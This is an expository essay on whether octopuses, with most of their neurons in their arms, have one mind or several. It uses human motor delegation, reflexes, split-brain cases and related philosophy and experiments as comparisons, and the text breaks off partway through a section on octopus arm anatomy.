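# Human Motor Delegation and the Split Brain as Models for Non-Human Minds with Distributed Control

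## The question and the ideas it needs

Some animals leave much of the control of their bodies to parts that work partly on their own. Philosophers discuss the octopus more than any other such animal. It has about 500 million neurons, and about 330 million of these lie outside the central brain, mostly in the arms, according to *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms*. Biologists understand the anatomy fairly well but agree much less about what it means for the animal's mind. Much of the argument relies on comparisons with movements that people make without attending to them and with people whose brain halves surgeons have disconnected.

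An octopus may have one mind and unusually capable limbs. Tamar Gutnick, who has tested octopuses in mazes, thinks so. In *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?*, an article from OIST, a research institute in Okinawa, Gutnick says octopuses have "one brain and eight very clever arms", not nine brains.

An octopus might have several minds. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) ask whether it might have two, or even nine, conscious perspectives on the world, and conclude that current evidence does not settle the question. Some behaviour suggests the possibility. In the Harvard Gazette's *Thinking like an octopus*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes how an octopus may behave in an unfamiliar tank with food at the centre. Several of its arms huddle in a corner, apparently for safety, while the rest appear to pull it towards the food. The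 article grants that there may be other explanations. One is that the octopus has a single mind with conflicting motives, like a dog that hesitates because it wants food but fears the room.

There may also be no good word for what an octopus has. *Why Octopuses Matter to Philosophy* suggests the phrase "intelligence without a unified self". Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, argue that the number of subjects in a body need not be a definite whole number. One of their examples starts from global workspace theories, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to other processes. A nervous system might send some information to every such process, some to only one cluster of them and some only to another. The theory doesn't specify when one subject with patchy communications becomes two subjects in close contact. Gottlieb and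 Fischer (2024), in *Counting subjects*, instead assume that there is always an objective answer to how many conscious subjects an animal contains.

Gottlieb and Fischer also name the "multitudes view", the claim that normal adults of some non-human species each contain more than one conscious subject. A plainer name is the many-subjects view. If it is true of octopuses, the consequences are partly ethical, because one octopus might count for several subjects when people weigh its interests. Rethink Priorities' *Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds* raises the same issue for people deciding where money would help animals most.

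### The two human cases

People walk, chew and change gear while thinking about something else. A driver can arrive home with hardly any memory of the turns. In these cases the person started the action and could have stopped it, but did not attend to the steps. If an octopus's brain starts a reach and leaves the arm to finish it, the octopus may relate to its arm roughly as a walker deep in thought relates to their legs. This comparison favours the view that the octopus has a single mind that takes little notice of much that its body does.

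The other case concerns the two halves of the human brain, which divide some tasks between them. The left half, for instance, handles most language. Normally the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of fibres, carries information between the halves. In the second half of the twentieth century, surgeons in the United States cut it in a number of adults to treat severe epilepsy. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter describes a "duality intuition" that each of these split-brain patients has two minds, and a rival "unity intuition" that each has one. According to *Split Brains*, Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit rejected both views and held that such patients have no countable number of minds. Birds come closer to this condition without surgery because they have no structure like the corpus callosum, and Birch and colleagues call them "natural split-brains".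 The split brain makes it at least conceivable that an octopus has several minds, although automatic movement in humans makes a single mind look likely.

### Three separate questions

Suppose a woman lifts a cup of coffee while telling a friend about her day. This raises three questions. The first is how her nervous system controls the movement. She means to drink, and processes she does not supervise set the force of her grip and the bend of her wrist. The second is how many minds are at work, and the ordinary answer is one. The third is what she feels, which might be the warmth of the cup or might be nothing much until she notices the cup is empty.

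The answers can vary independently. She notices the heat on Monday but not on Tuesday, when she is absorbed in her story, though her arm may work in nearly the same way on both days. So we can't infer what she felt from a description of the controls. We can't infer how many minds there are from it either. Her grip adjusts without her supervision, and nobody concludes that a second mind controls it, but if one did, an onlooker might see exactly the same lift. Even if we knew there was only one mind, we still wouldn't know whether it felt the warmth.

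Philosophers make the same distinctions in more technical terms. In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) distinguish the unity of experience from "neurophysiological unity", which would require conscious states to involve a single brain area or mechanism. A person's experiences could be unified even if many brain areas contribute to them. Gottlieb and Fischer treat how many minds there are and which of them are conscious as separate questions. They allow for "merely minded" subjects, which perceive and respond to the world but have no experiences.

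That category is useful because capable behaviour in people does not always come with feeling. Patients with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can use visual information from that part to guide action. Gottlieb and Fischer cite a patient with unilateral neglect, a condition in which people fail to notice things on one side. She did not consciously perceive the flames in a picture of a burning house, but when asked which of two houses she would rather live in, she consistently chose the one that was not on fire. An octopus arm might likewise do something clever without any feeling.

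The three questions are still related. Biologists can measure how an animal organises control, and any answer about minds or feelings will have to rely on those measurements. But inferring such an answer from the measurements requires a further premise, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

### Terms for control

In a system with *distributed control*, the parts control much of their own behaviour instead of carrying out detailed orders from one centre. For example, the octopus researcher David Gire says in Science Friday's *The Distributed Mind* that many small decisions can happen along an octopus arm, and that they need not agree.

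*Delegation* is a narrower idea, in which a centre sets a goal or starts an action and a subordinate process works out the details. For example, someone decides to sign a letter, and the hand produces the familiar loops. In *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, Carls-Diamante (2022) describes the octopus's brain as selecting an action and starting or ending it, while the arm's own nervous system holds the details of the movement. In *The Mind of an Octopus*, Godfrey-Smith gives the example of an octopus steering an arm through a transparent maze by sight. The eyes guide the arm's overall path, and the arm feels its way locally.

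Control can be distributed without being delegated. If a sucker grips whatever touches it, without any goal from the brain, it is acting locally but not filling in the details of a central plan. A person who walks while deep in thought did set out to walk, so an arm that finishes what the brain began is a better match for the walker than an arm that starts something by itself.

*Functional autonomy* is the degree to which a part can do its work without input from the rest of the system. The human visual cortex has very little. It has a clear job and clear boundaries, but, as Gottlieb and Fischer point out, it would no longer process visual information if it were removed. A severed octopus arm goes on gripping for a while. Because the term describes what a part can do in isolation, an arm that can grip after amputation may still receive a good deal of direction while attached.

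### Terms for minds and experience

A *subject of experience* is whatever has conscious experiences. But a thing can have a property only because something that makes it up or is inside it has that property. Gottlieb and Fischer borrow an example from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, in which Michelangelo's *David* is over six feet tall only because its marble is. In the same way, an animal might have a pain only because something inside it has the pain. When counting subjects, we count only the things that have experiences in their own right, and one body could contain several. The blog post *Cephalopods, Split-Brains and Siamese Twins* (2020) gives the intuition behind this, that one feeler cannot feel another's feeling, even if the two share a body and have similar feelings at the same moment.

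Other definitions of "subject" would change the count. Schwitzgebel and Nelson treat a subject as a bundle of experiences that all belong together, so two separate bundles are two subjects by definition. If "subject" means the whole human being, every split-brain patient is one subject, also by definition. *On Bayne and Chalmers’ Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) raises this problem for the well-known thesis that all of a subject's experiences at a time must be unified. The thesis is usually stated without defining "subject", and the paper argues that every plausible definition makes it trivially true.

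Experiences belong together when they have *phenomenal unity*, which means there is something it is like to have them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) uses the example of Mary, who waits at a red light while protesters cross the road and "Goodnight Irene" plays on the radio. There is something it is like for her to see the protesters, something it is like to hear the song, and something it is like to have both experiences together. A list of the separate experiences would leave out the last of these. If only Mary saw the protesters and only a passenger heard the song, both experiences would occur in the car, but nobody would have them together.

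Two mental states have *access unity* when their contents can be used together in report, reasoning and the control of action. For example, Mary can tell a friend that protesters were crossing while the song played, or turn the radio down to hear what they are chanting. Because Bayne and Chalmers define access by a state's causal role, access unity is much the easier of the two to test. An experimenter can present two pieces of information separately and see whether the animal ever combines them.

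Researchers cannot test phenomenal unity directly in a creature that cannot talk, so they tend to infer it from access unity. If two pieces of information never combine in behaviour, they conclude that the corresponding experiences are not unified. Schechter's case for two subjects in split-brain patients depends on this kind of inference. Bayne and Chalmers resist it because they think access unity could fail while phenomenal unity holds. The inference also assumes that there are experiences on both sides. This is a reasonable assumption for split-brain patients, but it is in doubt whether octopus arms have experiences at all.

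### What an analogy has to supply

In an argument from analogy, we observe that two things are alike in certain respects and infer that a further feature of one is also present in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the better-known thing the source and the other the target. Here the sources are human and the target is usually an octopus.

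Likeness alone does not justify an argument by analogy. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, obey the same logical rules. Swans of the same colour often flock together, but it does not follow that congruent line segments do. The argument lacks a connection, within the source, between the shared features and the feature to be carried over. The philosopher Mary Hesse required this connection to be causal. That seems too strict, since Benjamin Franklin argued well from laboratory electricity to lightning using a long list of correlated properties with no known causal link between them. Paul Bartha's later account requires only that there be some clear connection, which he calls a "prior association", and that no critical difference in the target would break it. For example,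 physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid. On Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

A good analogy needs shared features, a reason those features matter to the conclusion, and no difference that defeats it. Which differences matter depends on the conclusion. For example, an octopus's lack of a skeleton matters a great deal to how its arms move, but perhaps not at all to how many subjects it contains.

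People feel little of their own automatic movements, and one could argue from this that an octopus feels little of what its arms do, since both delegate the control of movement. But people may feel little of these movements because their attention is elsewhere, not because control is delegated. Delegation can continue under full attention: someone who watches her fingers closely while tying a shoelace still does not work out the force for each finger. If attention makes the difference, then the shared delegation is no evidence about what an octopus feels. Anyone making the argument would instead have to show that octopuses have something like attention and can withdraw it from their arms.

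The split-brain argument is that if the two poorly connected halves of a split brain are two subjects, then an octopus's brain and its eight loosely connected arms may be nine. Many philosophers deny that split-brain patients contain two subjects. Even if the patients do, the analogy would fail if experience depends on something that each half of a human brain has and an octopus arm lacks.

### Suggesting a hypothesis and supporting one

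Analogies can also suggest ideas worth testing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. This similarity gave him reason to guess that meperidine might also dull pain, and trials on animals and then on people showed that it did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a claim plausible can mean either that it deserves investigation or that it has some degree of probability. An analogy can give us good reason to investigate a claim without making it very probable.

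Godfrey-Smith (2019), in *Octopus experience*, suggests that an octopus sometimes uses attention to "pull itself together" and at other times lets its arms explore by themselves. He calls this "purely a conjecture", and says that science can guide the effort to imagine the animal's point of view but that the effort is not itself science. Taken that way, a human comparison can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong.

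A comparison can suggest a hypothesis, but it should not be mistaken for evidence. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light they emit for the patterns of a vibrating fork, until quantum theory explained the spectra in an entirely different way. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* gives a similar warning about animals, including cephalopods, the group that contains octopuses and squid. It says that projecting properties of our own minds into other species "will not be informative". This is a fair objection to treating the resemblance as a result, but it is too sweeping if it also rules out borrowing a hypothesis from the human case. A hypothesis about octopuses needs tests on octopuses, and Birch and colleagues suggest the obvious test of finding out how far information presented to the arms is available to the brain,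 and the reverse. The results would bear first on access unity, and drawing conclusions about what the animal feels would take a further argument.

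## How people delegate movement, and what they notice of it

The comparison between octopus arms and human movement assumes that people delegate most of the work of moving and then notice little of it. There is strong evidence for the first assumption, but it is harder to establish what people notice. Experimenters have asked people where their hand went and how sure they were, and have tested how well they felt a touch, and the results do not all agree.

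### One reach, level by level

When a man at a desk reaches for a mug, his brain first has to settle on a goal. Fasola, Betka and colleagues (2026), in *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, describe a goal-level layer of control that depends on premotor areas towards the front of the brain. This layer represents outcomes, such as getting a cursor to a target or producing a signature, without specifying which limb to use. People can write a recognisable letter "a" with a foot, for example. Movement scientists call this ability to reach one goal through different movements *motor equivalence*.

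The brain then needs a motor programme, a stored pattern of muscle commands that it can start, scale and stop as a unit. The psychologist Richard Schmidt proposed that practised movements rely on such programmes. Park (2026) explains in *Coordinative structures as scale-free networks* that the relative timing of the parts of a practised movement stays the same when someone speeds it up or slows it down, while its duration, size and force can all change. The man's brain can keep the pattern and adjust a few settings to reach a mug slightly further away. Park also describes a theory from Mitsuo Kawato and colleagues that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, learns an "inverse" model that turns a desired path into commands and a "forward" model that predicts what those commands will do.

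Once the hand is moving, the brain can compare the prediction with signals from the eyes and from proprioception, the sense of where the body's parts are. It corrects small mismatches automatically. The man may notice larger ones and can then correct them on purpose. Part of this process depends on the parietal lobe. *Functional specialization of the human posterior parietal cortex* (2025) reports that magnetic stimulation over a small parietal area called hV6A impaired people's ability to redirect a reach after the target shifted. Stimulation over three other areas did not.

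The fastest corrections come from the spinal cord. If a colleague knocks the man's arm, the stretched muscles begin to contract after 20 to 25 milliseconds, according to Torell, Rohlén and Dimitriou (2026), in *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex*. A "long-latency" reflex follows at about 50 milliseconds and probably involves both the brain and the cord. Voluntary responses in the upper arm start at about 100 milliseconds. The spinal reflex responds only to stretch in the local muscle, whereas the long-latency reflex adjusts for the mechanics of the whole arm, according to Kurtzer (2015), in *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways*.

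Torell and colleagues studied how much the goal influences these reflexes. They reanalysed two experiments, each with 16 people, in which a participant held a robot's handle and waited for a target to light up. At the signal to go, the robot pushed the hand 3.5 centimetres towards the target or away from it. In the earliest reflex, muscle activity depended mainly on the direction of the push and the load the arm was already carrying. Between 75 and 100 milliseconds after the push, it depended much more on where the target was. This suggests that a person's earlier decision can shape a reflex that happens too fast for them to make a new one.

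The spinal cord can also act without help from the brain. A person with a complete spinal injury has no sensation or voluntary movement below the injury. If a doctor pricks the sole of the foot, the leg may still bend at the hip, knee and ankle and pull the foot away. The person learns of the movement by seeing it. Because the cord can produce this coordinated, useful action, it has a good deal of functional autonomy, but over a narrow range that excludes decisions such as whether to fetch a mug.

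The patient reports feeling nothing during the withdrawal reflex, but that report comes from a brain that no longer receives signals from the leg. It cannot show whether the isolated cord feels anything. Few scientists believe that it does, though their reasons come from views about what experience requires.

### Bernstein's problem

The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein asked how a nervous system manages a body with so many moving parts. According to Park, the human body has about 600 skeletal muscles and roughly 100 mechanical degrees of freedom, or independent ways it can move. Each degree of freedom has a position and a speed, so describing the body's state at one moment takes about 200 numbers.

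The difficulty is partly the quantity and partly that most tasks have too many solutions. *Clarifying the Biomechanical Concept of Coordination* uses the example of an arm reaching for a point on a flat surface. Let the upper arm, forearm and hand have lengths *a*, *b* and *c*, and let the shoulder, elbow and wrist bend by angles *α*, *β* and *γ*. The fingertip is then at

*x* = *a* cos *α* + *b* cos(*α* + *β*) + *c* cos(*α* + *β* + *γ*)

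*y* = *a* sin *α* + *b* sin(*α* + *β*) + *c* sin(*α* + *β* + *γ*)

The target fixes *x* and *y*, which gives two equations for three unknown angles. For almost any point within reach, infinitely many combinations of angles work. You can check this by keeping a fingertip on a table while moving your elbow.

This may puzzle scientists without being a problem for the nervous system. *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance* points out that the brain's networks could produce the same solution every time. The main reason to doubt this is that people vary their solutions. Bernstein reported that when a blacksmith swings a hammer, the hammer's path varies less from swing to swing than the body postures that produce it. His report had flaws, but later movement scientists have kept the idea that the nervous system chooses flexibly among solutions.

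Delegation makes movement easier to control. The nervous system seems to group muscles into *synergies* that work together, and Park cites studies in which four to eight synergies account for most of the variation in muscle activity across many tasks. Controlling eight synergies is far simpler than controlling 600 muscles separately. Beginners use a cruder method, holding some joints stiff and releasing them as they improve.

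In *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019) explain the advantage of controlling movement at several levels. A higher level may send a signal as simple as a steering command, and a lower level, which receives proprioceptive signals, turns it into a detailed pattern of movement. The lower level can then serve many different goals without relearning how to walk for each one. For example, a simulated humanoid that has to learn a task by moving each joint independently will mostly flail. But if engineers first train a low-level controller on recordings of human movement, a second controller can learn the task by choosing among movements that already work. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* makes a similar point about the spinal cord, which handles fast feedback and so makes the body simpler for the brain to control.

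Merel and colleagues also describe a principle of "minimum intervention", in which the controller corrects only the errors that matter to the task. This would explain the variation in the blacksmith's elbow angle, since a slight difference needs no correction if the hammer still lands in the right place.

In an arrangement like this, the higher levels have little need for the details of a movement. We might therefore expect people to know what they are reaching for but very little about how they do it. We need experiments to find out whether this is true, because a system could delegate the details and still receive reports about them.

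### Corrections against instructions

*An 'automatic pilot' for the hand in human posterior parietal cortex* (Pisella et al., 2000) tested whether people can stop their hands from correcting a movement. Volunteers pointed quickly at a green dot on a touch screen. On 20% of trials, the dot jumped to one side as the finger started moving. When it jumped, one group of six people had to follow it, and another group of six had to stop in mid-air.

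People in the stop group should have stopped or, if they were too slow, touched the dot's original position. Instead, on 9% of the trials with a jump, their finger landed at the new position. They realised what they had done and were very frustrated. In movements lasting between 200 and 240 milliseconds, they went to the new position as often as the people who were trying to. The instruction began to make a difference in movements lasting 240 milliseconds, and the unwanted corrections had disappeared in those lasting about 300 milliseconds.

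In a second experiment, a green dot and a red dot swapped colours, so the correct target changed position although nothing on the screen moved. New groups of participants made only slow corrections when they had to follow the green dot, and no significant number of unwanted corrections when they had to stop. The fast process seems to respond to a change in position and to have no access to the colour rule.

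Six people is a small group. The 9% effect may sound small because the figure covers movements of every speed, including those too quick for anyone to correct and those slow enough to stop. The narrow window of time is better evidence than the percentage, because careless mistakes would have been spread across all speeds.

Later work has made the "automatic pilot" look less independent of the rest of the mind. In *Electrophysiological measures of response inhibition during “automatic” online reach corrections*, Striemer, Hudson and Hassall (2026) recorded brain activity in 34 people who had to either follow a jumping target or ignore it. They followed it significantly more often when told to. Surprisingly, signals that researchers associate with inhibition were larger when people followed the target than when they ignored it. Striemer and colleagues suggest that the brain must cancel the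 original movement before starting the correction. They also mention recent evidence that people's ability to suppress these corrections varies and is related to executive function, the abilities people use to plan and control impulses.

Pisella's participants saw the dot jump and knew their hand had gone to the wrong place, so people can be aware of a movement they don't control. Conversely, participants in *In pursuit of saccade awareness* (2026) had some voluntary control over the small "catch-up" jumps that eyes make when following a moving object, but hardly any awareness of them. So we can't use "automatic" and "unconscious" interchangeably.

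### Vision for action

The idea that people can guide their hands using visual information they aren't aware of comes largely from the psychologists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner. In 1986 Goodale and two colleagues moved a target while people's eyes were jumping towards it, a moment when people see poorly. The participants didn't notice the shift, but their hands went to the new position.

Goodale and Milner later studied D.F., a woman who could no longer recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. She could not say how a slot was tilted, but she could post a card through it. Goodale and Milner proposed that a *ventral* stream supports the visual perception people can report, while a *dorsal* stream, which runs to the parietal lobe, guides action. People with *optic ataxia* appear to have the opposite problem, since they can see an object but reach for it badly.

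One such patient, I.G., a 29-year-old woman, took part in Pisella's experiments after a stroke damaged both parietal lobes. She could say which way the dot had jumped, and she could stop her hand about as quickly as anyone else. But she made no unwanted corrections and very few fast corrections of any kind. She had to follow the dot deliberately, and said she found this harder than stopping because "you first need to work out the direction of the target jump". The control participants, whose hands followed the dot automatically, said following took less concentration than stopping.

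Perception and action are less neatly separated in the two patients than the theory suggests. I.G. pointed accurately at stationary dots when she could look straight at them, so the damaged area can't be necessary for all visually guided movement. Pisella and colleagues proposed that its most specific role is fast correction. D.F. was also poor at fast corrections when researchers gave her a similar test with jumping targets. They attributed this to parietal damage on both sides of her brain and concluded that she could no longer be considered a pure case of lost perception with intact action.

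It is also uncertain whether people in Goodale's 1986 experiment, and others like it, really see nothing of the shift. In *Visual Awareness and Action*, Taskiran, Göhringer and Schenk describe a new study that tests this with a forced choice between two answers, which can reveal awareness that people don't volunteer. They also test whether people still make the corrections while doing a second task. It seems safe to say that the hand can use visual information that a person does not report, but it is less certain that a whole visual pathway works outside awareness.

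### What people can report about their own movements

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, asked people about the movements themselves. Thirteen participants drew lines straight ahead on a tablet while a mirror hid the hand and showed a computer's version of the line. On some trials the computer tilted that version by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, and participants consistently steered the other way to make the line look straight. But when asked which way their hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the 13 got the direction wrong. They did no better in a second session, when they answered by drawing a line with their eyes closed.

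Fourneret and Jeannerod concluded that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate, but their result does not require so strong a conclusion. The participants had the impression that their hand had gone roughly where the line went. They may have felt its actual position but trusted their eyes instead.

Fasola and colleagues measured how large a deviation must be before people notice it. Twenty participants moved a cursor to a target, both with a joystick and by leaning with the whole body, while the computer turned the cursor's path by up to 30 degrees. After each trial they said whether the movement on the screen matched their own. They were equally likely to say yes or no at about 27 degrees for the hand and 22 degrees for the body. Earlier studies had found that people accept deviations of up to 6.5 to 15 degrees as their own, so the threshold evidently depends on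 the task. People who were good at noticing changes in one kind of movement tended to be good at noticing them in the other, with a correlation of 0.71.

Fasola and colleagues infer that awareness of movement usually draws on an abstract description of the action that the hand and trunk share. If so, the man reaching for his mug is aware of the reach at about the level at which he planned it. They acknowledge as a weakness of the design that people might have judged the cursor and ignored their bodies.

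Other experiments suggest that people know more than they report. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, had 31 people steer a cursor with a joystick, say whether the computer had turned its path, and rate their confidence in that answer. The deviations averaged about 20 degrees, and people missed roughly a third of them. But when they missed one, they were less confident in their answer the further the cursor had strayed. Their confidence tracked their accuracy about as well when they said no as when they said yes.

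The participants must also have used information that wasn't on the screen, perhaps from the hand. Pereira and colleagues calculated that someone who judged only by the cursor's largest error would have caught 42% of the deviations, but the participants caught 67%.

*Measuring motor awareness and metacognition of limb position* also suggests that people are poor at reporting the details of a movement but fairly good at judging how reliable their reports are. After each reach, fifty people looked at two paths and tried to pick out their own. They did worse than the researchers expected, especially when the two paths differed at the start, but they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

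People's reports can reflect changes in their movements that they didn't intend. Evans, Taylor and Landy (2025), in *Implicit adaptation’s effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence*, showed participants a cursor that swung up to 10 degrees to either side of the target regardless of how they moved, and told them to ignore it. Participants' reaches still drifted in the opposite direction, a known sign of unconscious adaptation. Their reports of where their hand was drifted too, but only about half of them became less confident as their reaches drifted.

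Attention may explain some of this. Kloss and Kunde (2026), in *Agents’ awareness of visuo-motor incongruency determines changes in haptic sensitivity*, asked people to draw circles with a hidden hand while watching a dot on a screen. Partway through some trials, the dot began to move further than the pen. People had to draw smaller circles to compensate, and they did so even when they didn't notice the change. Near the end of half the trials, a device gave the moving hand a very faint buzz.

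Participants were better at detecting the buzz on trials where they had noticed the change. Kloss and Kunde measured this with *d*′, a score that is zero for someone guessing. In the first experiment, it was 1.43 when people noticed the change, 1.14 when they missed it and 1.25 when there was no change to notice. A second experiment had similar results, with scores of 1.64, 1.32 and 1.21. Kloss and Kunde excluded many participants from both experiments, mostly because their detection rates were too high or too low to be useful.

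These results suggest that when people feel little of an automatic movement, the cause is inattention more than delegation. The participants compensated whether or not they noticed the change, but touch improved only when they noticed. The scores for unnoticed changes were still well above zero and about the same as for ordinary drawing, so the hand could still feel while making corrections the participants were unaware of.

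### Moving without proprioception

Ian Waterman's case shows how much of ordinary movement depends on signals people rarely think about. In 1971, when he was 19, an illness destroyed the nerve fibres that carry touch and proprioception from his body below the neck. His muscles still worked, and he could still feel pain and temperature. But he could not tell where his limbs were without looking, and at first could not control them.

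Waterman taught himself to sit, stand and eventually walk by watching his body and planning each movement. This takes constant concentration, and he may fall if the lights go out while he is standing. The effort he needs gives some idea of how much of their movement most people leave to run without supervision.

Even so, he doesn't consciously control every part of a movement. He decides where his arm should go and checks that it gets there, but he doesn't choose how hard each muscle should pull. His gestures also keep time with his speech, even when he can't see his hands. So people can lose one kind of feedback, pay much closer attention to their movements, and still delegate a great deal.

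A lack of proprioception can help in tasks where the visible effects of a movement conflict with the movement itself. Most people find such tasks hard, presumably because what they feel contradicts what they see. Kloss and Kunde cite another patient without bodily sensation who had no extra difficulty with the conflict.

### How automatic is skill?

In the 1980s the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed an influential account of when people need to pay attention to what they do. On their view, practised actions depend on *schemas*, stored routines such as braking at a red light. Sights, sounds and current goals activate schemas, which compete until the most active one wins. This competition is enough in familiar situations. A separate *supervisory attentional system* steps in when someone has to plan, deal with something new or dangerous, fix a mistake or resist a habit. It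 strengthens some schemas and weakens others, but doesn't carry out the movements itself.

The account makes sense of some effects of brain damage. Patients with frontal lobe damage may pick up and use whatever objects are in front of them, as though nothing were restraining the schemas. Pisella and colleagues gave their stop task to one such patient. Her hand followed the dot every time it jumped, although throughout the task she could repeat the instruction to stop.

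It also applies to the absent-minded driver, an example philosophers have discussed for decades. In *Getting It Together*, Comstock and Bauer (2018) retell a version by the philosopher Peter Carruthers. A driver speeding down a highway is daydreaming about a holiday, suddenly notices a truck just ahead and brakes in time. The driver remembers nothing of the previous few minutes. Carruthers held that there was nothing it was like to drive during those minutes, and that all animal experiences are like that.

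Drivers who can't remember driving may still have felt themselves doing it at the time. *Cephalopods, Split-Brains and Siamese Twins* points out that we can do something without feeling that we are doing it, and that we can also feel it and then forget. Either would leave the driver with no memory of driving. Interrupting drivers to ask what they are experiencing doesn't help either, because the question makes them attend to the road.

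Comstock and Bauer reply to Carruthers using distinctions from the philosopher Michael Tye. The driver may lack *introspective* consciousness, which is awareness of one's own perceptions. But the driver tells cars from trees and steers around bends, and so has what Tye calls *discriminatory* and *responsive* consciousness. Comstock and Bauer conclude that the driver is conscious in some sense. They are right, but this doesn't settle whether the drive felt like anything, since they allow that someone could discriminate and respond without any feeling. The driver may have felt the road faintly, without reflecting on it, or may have felt nothing.

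The example may also exaggerate how automatic driving is. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain argued in 2016 that skilled action is a *mesh* of attention and automatic processes. Practice makes the details of a movement more automatic, which frees attention for the situation and for what to do next. An experienced driver no longer thinks about the clutch but does watch for a cyclist who may be about to turn. The driver's mind can wander on an empty road, where there is little to watch for, but driving on an icy road requires attention.

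Opponents of the mesh view hold that experts do best when they don't think about what they are doing. In one well-known experiment, experienced golfers putted worse when they had to monitor their swing than when they had to listen for a tone. The view's supporters can reply that the golfers had to attend to the wrong thing, because an expert may have good reason to think about the slope of the green but has none to monitor the stages of a simple putt.

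Results from simple laboratory tasks are hard to use against either side. Fasola and colleagues found that people reached slightly more accurately while naming colours. This shows that an easy reach needs little attention, but the same may not hold for a difficult climb or a crowded junction, where attention should matter most according to the mesh view. Everyday driving suggests that the mesh view is right about these harder cases.

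### A hand that acts against its owner's wishes

In the cases so far, the person wanted to do roughly what the body did. Pisella's participants had set out to touch the dot, and the daydreaming driver meant to make the trip. But in people with *anarchic hand*, one hand carries out purposeful actions that they did not intend and may be trying to prevent. It may undo a button that the other hand has just fastened, or grab an object and not let go. Fasola and colleagues note that the condition most often follows damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes, the front of the corpus callosum, or nearby premotor and parietal areas.

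These patients are usually well aware of what the hand is doing but lack the sense of doing it. Some people who are paralysed on one side have nearly the opposite problem, *anosognosia*, and don't recognise that a limb no longer moves. So noticing a movement is different from experiencing it as one's own, and either can go wrong.

Anarchic hand is hard to describe as delegation, because the person never set the goal. In one explanation, which follows Norman and Shallice, the sight of a cup activates the routine for grasping it, as it does in everybody, but the damaged brain can't suppress the routine. The hand's movement then looks planned, although it is only a habit. Pisella and colleagues asked whether their own participants' unwanted corrections might be a normal equivalent. The two are somewhat alike, but an anarchic hand can carry out a whole action, while the corrections were part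 of a movement the person had chosen to make, and voluntary control took over within about a tenth of a second.

The other explanation is that the hand's movements are intended, but by a part of the brain that the speaking patient can't access. When the damage is confined to the frontal lobe, the escaped habit is the simpler explanation. When the damage includes the corpus callosum, it is harder to be sure, because each hand is then controlled mainly by one half of the brain, and the two halves can no longer fully communicate.

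## How control is shared between an octopus's brain and its arms

An octopus arm has no bones or joints and can bend in any direction at any point along its length, so Bernstein's problem is much harder for an octopus than for a person. Like a tongue or an elephant's trunk, the arm is a *muscular hydrostat*, a structure whose muscles supply both force and support. Because its volume stays constant, the arm gets longer when the muscles that run across it squeeze it thinner. If an arm were a cylinder, reducing its radius by 10% would make it about 23% longer.

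Sivitilli, Smith and Gire (2022) argue in *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* that calculating every bend of eight such arms would be too much for any central planner, so the octopus leaves much of the work to the nervous system in the arms. Experiments on severed arms support this, but experiments on whole animals show that the brain can also steer an arm, learn from what the arm touches and overrule at least one of its reflexes.

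### Neurons and fibres

The usual neuron counts go back to the anatomist J. Z. Young, who studied the common octopus, *Octopus vulgaris*, in the 1960s. Sivitilli and colleagues give about 350 million neurons for the arms and 170 million for the brain. The brain figure includes about 120 million in the optic lobes, which process vision, leaving about 50 million for the rest of the brain.

Published neuron counts for the arms vary a little. *Motor control pathways in the nervous system of Octopus vulgaris arm* (Zullo, Eichenstein and colleagues, 2019) gives more than 40 million neurons per arm, or at least 320 million in all, and 180 million for the brain. Comparisons between the arms and the brain vary much more, partly because some writers leave out the optic lobes. By Sivitilli and colleagues' figures, the arms have about twice as many neurons as the brain if the optic lobes are included,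 and about seven times as many if they are not. *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms* (Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale, 2024) gives four times as many, which matches neither ratio.

The arms' larger share of the neurons doesn't show that they are in charge, because the cerebellum has about four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain and nobody thinks it controls a person's behavior.

Young estimated that about 32,000 nerve fibres carry signals from the brain to the arms and 140,000 carry signals back. The total is about 172,000, or one fibre for every 2,000 neurons in the arms. The often-quoted figure of about 30,000 seems to count only the outgoing fibres.

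Relatively few nerve fibres carry signals between an octopus's brain and its arms in either direction. The suckers have about 18 million sensory neurons, nearly 130 for each fibre that enters the brain. Each arm has about 380,000 motor neurons but receives only about 4,000 fibres from the brain. So the brain can't have a separate fibre to every motor neuron, and it can't receive all the details of what every sucker touches. It could still send an arm a brief command that changes everything the arm does.

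### The wiring of an arm

The axial nerve cord runs down the middle of each arm. It consists of a layer of nerve cell bodies wrapped around a dense tangle of connections. Two thick bundles of fibres run along one side of the cord and link the arm with the brain. An arm has 200 to 300 suckers, and the cord swells next to each one. Each swelling contains about 130,000 neurons, most of which seem to combine sensory and motor signals. Each sucker also contains its own small cluster of neurons. Anatomists have used the name "sucker ganglion" for both the cluster and the swelling, so descriptions of the arm can be confusing.

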